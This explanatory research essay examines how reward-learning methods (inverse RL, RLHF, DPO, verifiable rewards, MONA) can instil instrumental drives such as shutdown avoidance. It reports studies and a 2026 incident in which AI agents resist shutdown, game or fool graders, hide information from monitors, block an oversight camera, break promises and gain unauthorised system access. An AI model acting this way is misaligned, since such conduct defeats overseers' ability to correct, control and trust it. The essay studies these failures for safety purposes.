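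The shutdown example shows how much the learned reward depends on this penalty. Suppose an observer knows that an agent enters the hub and then chooses A. The table shows the results of applying Ng and Russell's criteria with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1. The last column shows the results of the sealed-hub check. The calculation is not from their paper.

| Penalty λ | Learned state rewards | Non-zero rewards | Still prefers a sealed hub to "off" |
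|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 in A and the hub, −1 in "off", B and C | 5 | yes |
| 1 to 5 | 1 in A, −1 in "off", B and C | 4 | yes |
| 5 to 10 | 1 in A, −1 in "off" | 2 | yes |
| 10 to 19 | 1 in A | 1 | no |
| Above 19 | none | 0 | no |

The observed behaviour is the same in every row. The penalty alone determines whether the learned reward is sparse, and whether an agent that maximises it avoids "off" only to reach A. In the first three rows, the agent dislikes being off in itself. These different preferences have the same best plan, so the observer has no evidence for choosing between them.

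A sparse result doesn't show that the expert's preference was agentic either. For example, if the observed agent switches itself off but would have chosen A from the hub, a penalty between 5 and 10 produces a single reward of 1 in "off".

Recent papers don't all use sparsity to resolve the same ambiguity. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, return to Ng and Russell's formulation because most later methods solve nonconvex problems, which is a drawback when results must be robust and reproducible. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* assumes a different kind of sparsity, in which rewards seldom change over time but can be non-zero everywhere. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, choose a centroid, a kind of average,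 of the rewards that fit the behaviour.

Averaging tends to produce dense rewards. In the shutdown example, a plain average of all state rewards between −1 and 1 that fit the choice of A is positive in A and the hub and negative in "off", B and C. These signs match the first row of the table.

### What the data leave open

A method's freedom to choose among rewards depends on the kind of data it learns from. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked this out for many data sources in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into data. If the true reward is R\*, a learner with unlimited data can at best narrow the candidates down to the rewards R′ for which f(R′) = f(R\*). The true reward is then only partially identifiable. The table gives some of their results.

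| What the learner observes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | every change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| An expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
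| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | the rewards of impossible transitions |

A very wide range of rewards fits the data in the first row. For example, whatever the expert's goal is, a reward of 0 for each optimal action and −1 for every other action fits. An agent with that reward never has to look more than one step ahead, even if the expert was planning many steps ahead.

In the next two rows, the candidates include shaped versions of the true reward. On the four-state chain, where the agent earns 1 for advancing to the end, the data fit that single reward as well as they fit the three penalties for staying. The method's tie-breaking rule then determines whether the learned reward looks sparse. The choice of reward does no harm if the agent works in the same environment, because all the shaped versions rank policies the same way.

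Enough comparisons of short clips can distinguish the original chain reward from the version with penalties. With the original reward, advancing from state 2 and staying there both earn 0, so raters should split evenly between the two clips. With the penalties, staying earns −0.09, so about 52% of raters should prefer the clip in which the agent advances. Noise in the raters' choices is useful because the size of the majority shows how much better one clip is, while perfectly consistent raters would show only which one is better.

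None of these sources determines what the agent would want in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data are invariant to S′-redistribution, then for any choice of expected values where the new transition probabilities differ from the old, some reward has those values and fits the data perfectly. Sealing the hub changes the transition probabilities, so the learner can't tell from demonstrations in the original environment whether the expert avoided "off" as a means or as an end, unless it also assumes that rewards don't depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity.

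These results assume unlimited data and a learner with the right model of how people produce those data. Collecting more data helps less with the second assumption. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert notes that reward functions are supposed to be stable, while people's preferences drift and depend on how the options look on a screen. Even a person with stable preferences may not judge clips the way the learner assumes.

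### Rewards learned from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviours, a model learns a reward function from their choices, and the system trains on that function. Lambert notes that the RLHF literature seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two are closely related.

The standard model of choice, which became popular through a paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, adds up the rewards in each clip:

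P(person prefers clip 1) = σ(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2).

The logistic function σ turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half and a large difference into near certainty. The sum is called the partial return because it leaves out everything after the clip ends. Training adjusts the reward function to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates a problem with this model using a robot on a grid that is rewarded only for reaching the treasure in one corner. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either of two clips, the model predicts that a person is indifferent between them, even when the robot approaches the treasure in one and moves away from it in the other. Real people would presumably prefer the clip in which it approaches.

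#### Judging by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examine what happens if people judge clips by regret instead. They use the optimal advantage of an action,

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s),

where V\*(s) is the best return available from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the best return available after taking action a there. The advantage is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other, so it measures what a mistake costs. In the regret model, people compare the sums of advantages instead of the sums of rewards.

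In one illustration, every step gives a reward of −1 and both clips last two steps, so both have a partial return of −2. But one clip follows an optimal path and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that people will usually choose the first clip, while the standard model predicts an even split.

A learner that assumes the standard model fits a number to each transition. If people judge by regret, the numbers that best explain their choices are the advantages, A\*, which the learner then treats as the reward function. On the chain, this turns the single reward for finishing into the three penalties for staying.

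Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact optimal advantages, A\*, as rewards preserves the set of optimal policies. Shaping the original reward with the optimal values and averaging over chance outcomes gives A\*, so an agent rewarded with A\* can act optimally without lookahead, whatever the discount factor. A definition of "agentic" based on sparsity or foresight would classify this reward as non-agentic, although the agent behaves just as it would with the original reward.

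In the shutdown example, suppose the raters want the agent to earn 1 per step in A, and they judge by regret. With γ = 0.9, the learned reward is −8.1 for switching off, −9 for choosing B or C, and 0 for everything else. The raters see staying on as a way to reach A, but the learned reward penalises switching off directly, so even an agent that maximises only its next reward will avoid shutdown.

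If the hub were sealed, the reward for staying in it would determine whether the agent still avoided shutdown. Exact shaping would make this reward −0.9 per step, leaving the agent indifferent between the hub and "off". But the raters never saw anyone stay in the hub, so the learned function could assign any reward to staying. If that reward is 0, the agent prefers the sealed hub to "off" and avoids shutdown even though doing so serves no further goal.

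If people judge clips by regret, their comparisons can't show whether the original reward was sparse. The comparisons reveal only advantages, which determine a reward only up to shaping and S′-redistribution. The same limit applies to demonstrations from an expert whose mistakes become rarer as they lose more return. If people instead judge clips by partial return, their comparisons can identify a sparse reward.

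#### Bias for or against ending the task

The result about optimal policies requires exact advantages, but a method that learns from data will make errors. For example, if all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices, so the data can't determine the constant. This matters for shutdown because the constant can determine whether an agent prefers its task to end, as in the chain example. The stronger identifiability result for clips avoids the problem because it includes clips of different lengths, even empty ones.

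Knox and colleagues tested the effect in 2023 on 90 small gridworlds, with artificial raters that judged by regret. They looked for loops, paths that return to their starting point. If some loop has a positive total reward, an agent that doesn't discount future reward never finishes, because it can keep gaining reward by going round the loop. If every loop has a negative total, the agent finishes to stop the losses. They compared this non-discounting agent with one that takes the action with the highest learned score in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which would do better.

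Adding examples of what happens after a task ends, with a reward of 0 for each further step, moved the learned numbers closer to true advantages but did not eliminate the errors. Knox and colleagues warn that learned rewards still often have an arbitrary bias towards ending a task or continuing it. A learned reward can therefore make an agent avoid or seek an ending when the raters expressed no such preference.

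The evidence that people do judge by regret is older and limited. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) found that the regret model described human choices better than partial return did, and that the rewards learned with it performed better. The paper left tests with deep learning to later work. Knox and colleagues don't claim that the model fits everyone, but they think people rarely ignore where a clip starts, where it ends and how much luck it involved, which is enough to make partial return doubtful.

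### Rewards for language models

Whether a language model's reward is sparse depends on what counts as one action. Knox and colleagues describe how developers of early chat systems, including ChatGPT, treated a whole reply as one action with one score and ignored later turns of the conversation, which amounts to setting the discount factor between turns to 0. If a reply is one action, the reward is immediate. But the system generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and receives no reward until the last, so the same score is a sparse, delayed reward when each token counts as an action.

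Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the score is an ordinary reward, because a reply can affect the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already includes those effects, as far as the raters foresaw them. On this reading, a reply that serves a later purpose scores well only if raters recognise the purpose and approve of it. This reading again assumes that raters judge by regret.

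#### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the usual RLHF objective, which is the reward for an answer minus a penalty, with weight α, for moving away from a reference model. If the model π is optimal for that objective, the reward for answer y to prompt x must be

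r(x, y) = α log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α log Z(x).

The term with Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a reward that the model's own probabilities define. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this reward splits into one part per token:

α log[π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far)].

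A small example shows the effect. An answer has two tokens, each either X or Y, and the reference model picks each with probability one half. Only the answer XX is correct, and its reward is log 5 (about 1.61), which keeps the probabilities simple. The arithmetic uses the formulas above with α = 1.

| Token | Reward if paid at the end | Probability after training | Implicit token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
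| X first | 0 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Y first | 0 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| X after X | 1.61 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Y after X | 0 | 0.17 | −1.10 |
| X after Y | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Y after Y | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

For every answer, the two implicit rewards add up to the original reward minus 0.69. DPO has therefore turned one non-zero reward into four without changing the ranking of answers. This is potential shaping again, and the implicit token reward acts as the advantage in a problem that includes the penalty for diverging from the reference model. The equivalence assumes that raters judge whole answers by their reward and that training reaches the optimum, so it holds only approximately for a real model.

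#### Final answers and single steps

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace raters with a program that checks the result. The system receives 1 if the checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse by design and doesn't depend on a choice of regulariser. It also doesn't depend on how the system reaches the answer, so any value the system places on a useful intermediate result should come from the chance of passing the check. A longer time limit or another attempt would also raise that chance, if the system could obtain them.

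Developers can also reward each step of the reasoning, which gives a dense signal, but the preference then depends on what they reward. Suppose a scorer estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. The estimate is 0.2 at the start and 0.5, 0.6 and 1 after three steps. If the reward for each step is the change in the estimate, the three rewards are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. They add up to 0.8, which is the final reward of 1 minus the initial estimate. As long as the final estimates match the checker's results, the total for every solution to the same problem is its final-answer reward minus 0.2, so rewarding the change in the estimate is a shaped version of the final-answer reward.

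If the reward is instead the estimate itself, the three steps earn 0.5, 0.6 and 1. A superfluous step that leaves the estimate at 0.6 earns another 0.6. Without a limit on length or a strong enough discount, the system gets more reward by adding such steps than by finishing. Both schemes are dense and use the same estimates, but the second repeatedly rewards the system for being in a promising position.

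### When a means becomes part of the reward

Marklund and colleagues study this error in general. They call it conflation of reward and value, where the value of a state is the reward that a person expects to follow from it. A learned or hand-written reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from scaling and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*.

Here r is the true reward, V\* is the value of each state under the optimal policy, and β (between 0 and 1) is the degree of conflation. In this model the agent maximises its average reward per step instead of a discounted sum of rewards, so V\* measures how much better or worse than average the agent can expect to do from each state.

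Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal at each step. There the reward is −1 per step, and the agent can stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the terminal goal, receives a large reward M once, and returns to the common state. The best policy always moves on, and its average reward is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1.

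With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the values in Marklund and colleagues' diagrams, the best average reward is about 1.12. The value of the instrumental goal is 16.8 higher than that of the common state because the big reward is only one step away. Even a small share of this value makes staying there attractive. By the arithmetic of the example, the agent settles at the instrumental goal once β exceeds about 0.13, and its true average reward falls from 1.12 to −1, the lowest possible.

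Less conflation is enough to cause harm when the terminal goal is rarer and more valuable. An agent that always moves on collects M roughly once every 1/ε steps, or about εM per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects about βM per step from the conflated reward. For very large M, staying therefore yields more reward once β is slightly above ε. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any degree of conflation β, however small, the agent ends up with the worst policy if ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For β = 0.1, the conditions are ε below 1/30 and M above 900. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the case with M = 20 shows.

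#### How learning from choices causes it

Conflation can come from the standard model of human choice. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of its rewards plus the value of its last state, but the learner models them as judging by the sum of rewards alone. If each comparison is between single transitions from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, this leads to the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.08.

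This seems to conflict with Knox and colleagues' finding that the same mistaken assumption can be harmless. The two models of human judgement differ only in that the regret model also subtracts the value of the state in which a clip begins, so a clip gets no credit for starting in a good position. When both clips begin in the same state and nothing is random, that value cancels and the two models predict the same choices.

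The difference then comes from what each learner can represent. A reward for each state and action can represent the advantages, and using these as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Marklund and colleagues' learner assigns rewards only to states, so it can fit the choices only by learning the values.

#### Where it does harm

Conflation is sometimes harmless. In the shutdown example, suppose people want the agent to spend its time in A. The conflated reward also rewards being in the hub, but A has both the highest reward and the highest value, and the agent can stay there forever, so it goes to A for every β. Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation: high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and states it can visit often that have high value but well-below-average reward.

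In experiments from 2018 by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. It could return to the rung any number of times, whereas completing the level ended the game. Hand-written rewards have caused similar failures. In a 1998 experiment, an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a goal learned to circle the goal without reaching it.

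Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, and a reward learned from therapists' transcripts would probably value this early success. Because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, the system might keep repeating the first exercise. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example, and that their formula for conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

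#### Staying on as an end

In one of their cases, people want an AI system to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are instrumentally useful, so a conflated reward gives the system credit for them. The system may then stay on to keep collecting that reward.

A small calculation (not from the paper) shows how little conflation this takes. A system is in a waiting state, where it can keep waiting or shut down. The true reward is 0 for each step of waiting and a one-time 1 for shutting down. With γ = 0.9, the waiting state has a value of 0.9, so the conflated reward is 0.9β for each step of waiting and still 1 for shutdown. Under the conflated reward, waiting forever is worth 9β and shutting down at the next step is worth 0.9β + 0.9, so the system never shuts down if β exceeds 1/9. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.01.

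The people's preference in this case is non-agentic by any of the proposed standards, since it gives a system no reason to survive. The system resists shutdown anyway, as an end in itself. It would prefer to remain in the waiting state even if shutdown became impossible. The distinction between agentic and non-agentic preferences concerns which means a given final goal calls for, and it does not account for a learning method that turns one of those means into a final goal.

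In December 2025, Van Roy still listed conflation as an open problem in reward learning, and described a possible remedy from his earlier work with Marklund. The learner assumes that people judge by bootstrapped return, and fits separate reward and value functions. In principle, the reward function can then stay sparse while the value function accounts for people's preference for promising positions.

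Whether it does depends again on the data and on how people judge. If both clips always begin in the same state, the learner can shift any potential from the value function into the reward function without changing its predictions, so the choices don't determine whether the reward is sparse. If the clips begin in different states, the learner can't do this without changing its predictions. But if people judge by regret, the learner can fit their choices perfectly by setting the value function to zero and using the advantages as the reward, which makes the reward dense again.

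## What trained language models show

The same human judgements can produce a sparse reward or a dense one, depending on the learning method. Researchers could test whether this changes a trained model's behaviour by training copies of one model on different rewards and comparing how often the copies try to survive, gain resources or escape control. The DReST experiments ran a similar test on four language models, but with a reward designed to remove one specific preference. Most other evidence comes from successive stages of a single model's training, or from finished models that differ in many ways.

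### Three training signals in one model family

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed the open language model OLMo-3-7B-Think through three stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on comparisons between answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. RLVR's reward is sparse, coming only at the end of an answer, whereas DPO's implicit reward is spread over every token. If sparse rewards made models more agentic, instrumental behaviour should increase during RLVR.

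At 16 points in training, the model answered the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark for testing whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The prompts cover deception, hacking, self-copying, evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and strategically appearing aligned. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.5 or more counted as instrumental.

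| Point in training | Share of answers scored as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 38.2% |
| RLVR, steps 50 to 600 | 31.6% to 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end.

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise early in RLVR to a peak at step 200, then a decline. The evidence for the rise is weak, because the ten checkpoints from step 50 to step 600 average 37.4%, about the same as after DPO. Most of the increase therefore came before RLVR began. The decline is clearer, since 13 answers stopped counting as instrumental between SFT and the final model and only three started to. A sign test on those counts (not from the paper) gives a p-value of about 0.02.

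Gemini 2.0 Flash, used as a second judge, may provide no independent support for the trend. It scored the same answers as GPT-4o, and the two judges agreed on 68.75% of them on average, rising to 88.2% for the final model. But after SFT and again at the end, the agreement rate is exactly 100% minus GPT-4o's instrumental rate, and the average gap between the two judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score. Both would happen if Gemini had scored every answer zero. Agreement would then have risen only because GPT-4o's instrumental rate fell.

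Some prompts also encourage the behaviour they test for. One puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend, and asks it to include steps that "humans may not immediately notice". Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so if RLVR trained the model to reason at greater length, more answers may have been cut off before they reached a plan.

Even if the decline is real, it doesn't show that sparse rewards make models less agentic. The training stages also differ in data and length, and RLVR started from a model that DPO had already changed. Mathematics problems also give a model little to gain from surviving or acquiring resources. Alparslan and colleagues add that RLVR may have made the model less likely to express such reasoning without removing whatever produces it.

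Other researchers suspect that this kind of training has the opposite effect. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), researchers at Palisade suggested that self-preserving behaviour could come partly from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. But a model can also acquire such behaviour without any reward. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned to argue for their own continued operation by training on example answers. One model, acting as a university help desk during an account migration, scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although it neither refused nor deceived anyone. Such behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the kind of reward used to train a model.

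### Testing whether the behaviour is a means

A benchmark can also test whether a model takes an action because it is useful, even if the benchmark can't identify the reward responsible. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten recent models seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling the controls that would shut down a training run. They judged what the models did by checking the state of the computer system afterwards, rather than by asking a language model.

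The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. These differences can't be attributed to the type of reward, because the developers' training methods also differ in many other ways.

The more informative comparisons change one feature of the task at a time:

| Change to the task | Effect on the rate of shortcuts |
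|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | +15.7 percentage points |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Describe success as critical | no change |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 points |

The last row resembles the sealed-hub check in the shutdown example. When the permitted shortcut no longer helped with the task, the rate at which models took it fell from about 8% to 0.5%, so most of this behaviour seems to have been a means to completing the task. In 74 of the 83 cases where the records clearly showed that a model took a shortcut to complete the task, it had tried the official procedure first.

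This supports a link between usefulness and behaviour, but not the idea that models seek power whatever their goal. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. They also warn that ambiguous instructions caused much of the shutdown resistance in earlier experiments that found high rates of it.

### MONA

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a more direct way to remove some instrumental incentives, by changing how training uses rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses an early action to set up a high reward that its designers would not want it to get. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains each action using only the reward for that step, so the agent gains nothing now from a reward it might get later. To avoid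 producing an agent with no foresight, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later:

chosen action = the action with the highest (immediate reward + overseer's approval).

The overseer bases this approval on a prediction, not on what happens after the action. Lowering the discount factor alone would also make the agent short-sighted but would not replace the lost foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control later states and rewards, while a MONA agent does not. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for example by misleading the overseer.

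#### Three tests

In the first test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct test cases, whether or not they covered the problem well. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivial tests that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of this reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

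In the second, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never caught this. The MONA model didn't use nationality and scored about as well as possible without it.

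The third test was a small gridworld in which an agent earned reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked released results and found that the ordinary agent blocked the camera to score twice in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never did so, and completed the task as intended in 99.9%.

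In the two language-model tests, both training methods used the same rewards but differed in whether they passed later rewards back to earlier actions. The tests therefore provide much better evidence about cause than a comparison of finished models. None of the experiments tested self-preservation or general resource-seeking, although blocking the camera is a simple case of disabling oversight to get more reward.

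#### A partial replacement

Skalse's question is about replacing a reward that produces instrumental goals with one that doesn't. MONA does not always achieve this, as applying it to the shutdown example shows (this calculation is not from the paper). Suppose people value time in A, with γ = 0.9. An overseer who judges the first move by its prospects gives the hub an approval of 8.1 and "off" an approval of 0. The MONA agent therefore enters the hub, as an ordinary agent would.

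The difference appears when people want the agent to switch off. If the overseer gives "off" even slightly more approval than the hub, the MONA agent switches off, because it gives no weight to later rewards in A. An ordinary agent would switch off only if the penalty for entering the hub outweighed those rewards. A MONA agent can therefore still behave instrumentally, but it has an incentive to use only means that the overseer approves of at the time.

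This depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. If the approval exactly matched the optimal advantages discussed earlier, the MONA agent would behave like an ordinary agent and learn the same hacks. Farquhar and colleagues found a related failure in the loan test when they had a fixed model finish the task and used its result as the approval, instead of asking for a prediction. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its summary, and nationality again affected the decisions.

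MONA also can't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that recognises the expected test cases and returns stored answers. Smaller steps make such hacks easier to spot, but developers have to judge how much harm an agent could do in one step.

The main drawback of MONA is lower performance, because an agent trained this way is unlikely to learn a good plan whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled top Go players before they recognised it as brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is usually the better option.

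Training on approval that a model has learned to predict may reduce task performance more. In Heath's small follow-up, the best agent trained this way never hacked but did what was intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

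### What the model is pursuing

MONA's theorem is about the incentives that training creates. A trained model may still have goals that those incentives don't explain, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pursue reward hacks that its training did not encourage.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies one way this gap can arise. A model rewarded for solving problems may learn to aim at solving them, or at doing whatever it thinks the grader (the process that assigns the reward) will reward. The two goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

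To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks by any means and company leaders who want honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish it. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, neither of which had received safety training.

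| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that later models might absorb the documents better, but none adequately accounted for the change.

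This makes it harder to infer a model's goal from how it responds to shutdown. A model may accept shutdown in a test because it expects the grader to reward acceptance, but resist in another setting where it expects a different response to be rewarded. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as an instrumental goal, to avoid being modified.

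### The 2026 incidents

Real incidents raise the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators who had spent six days at OpenAI concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the system scoring their work. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, likewise described a sustained effort to make the scorer accept results obtained by cheating.

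If this reading is right, the unauthorised access was a means to a better score, as one would expect from the instrumental convergence thesis. But outsiders can't tell which kind of reward, if any, led to it, because OpenAI has not published the agents' training rewards and there was no comparison group of otherwise identical agents trained on a different reward. Even if OpenAI did publish them, the agents might have been pursuing something else, such as the approval of whatever they believed was grading them.

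METR has called for investigations that should examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These could fill part of this gap. Such an investigation might find a training task that rewarded similar behaviour, but showing that the task caused the incident would still require training a model without it and comparing the two models.

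### A controlled training study

A study designed for Skalse's question would give every group the same starting model, tasks, tools and amount of training, and vary only the reward. One group could receive a final-answer reward and another an equivalent step-by-step version. These two rewards encode the same preferences, so a reliable difference between the groups would have to come from how training uses the reward. To test whether the preferences themselves matter, the study would also need groups with rewards that encode different preferences.

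The training tasks must sometimes make survival, resources or access useful. If they never do, as with mathematics problems, a low rate of instrumental behaviour may mean only that such behaviour didn't help the model in training. Researchers should also compare models of similar skill, since an agent can look safe because it is incompetent, as Heath's agent shows.

The tests should include versions in which the instrumental action no longer helps, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did, and should vary what the models believe about the grader. By a standard calculation, the study would need roughly 430 independent test runs per group to distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate reliably. It would also need several separately trained models in each group, because hundreds of runs of one model can't show whether training again on the same reward would produce the same behaviour.
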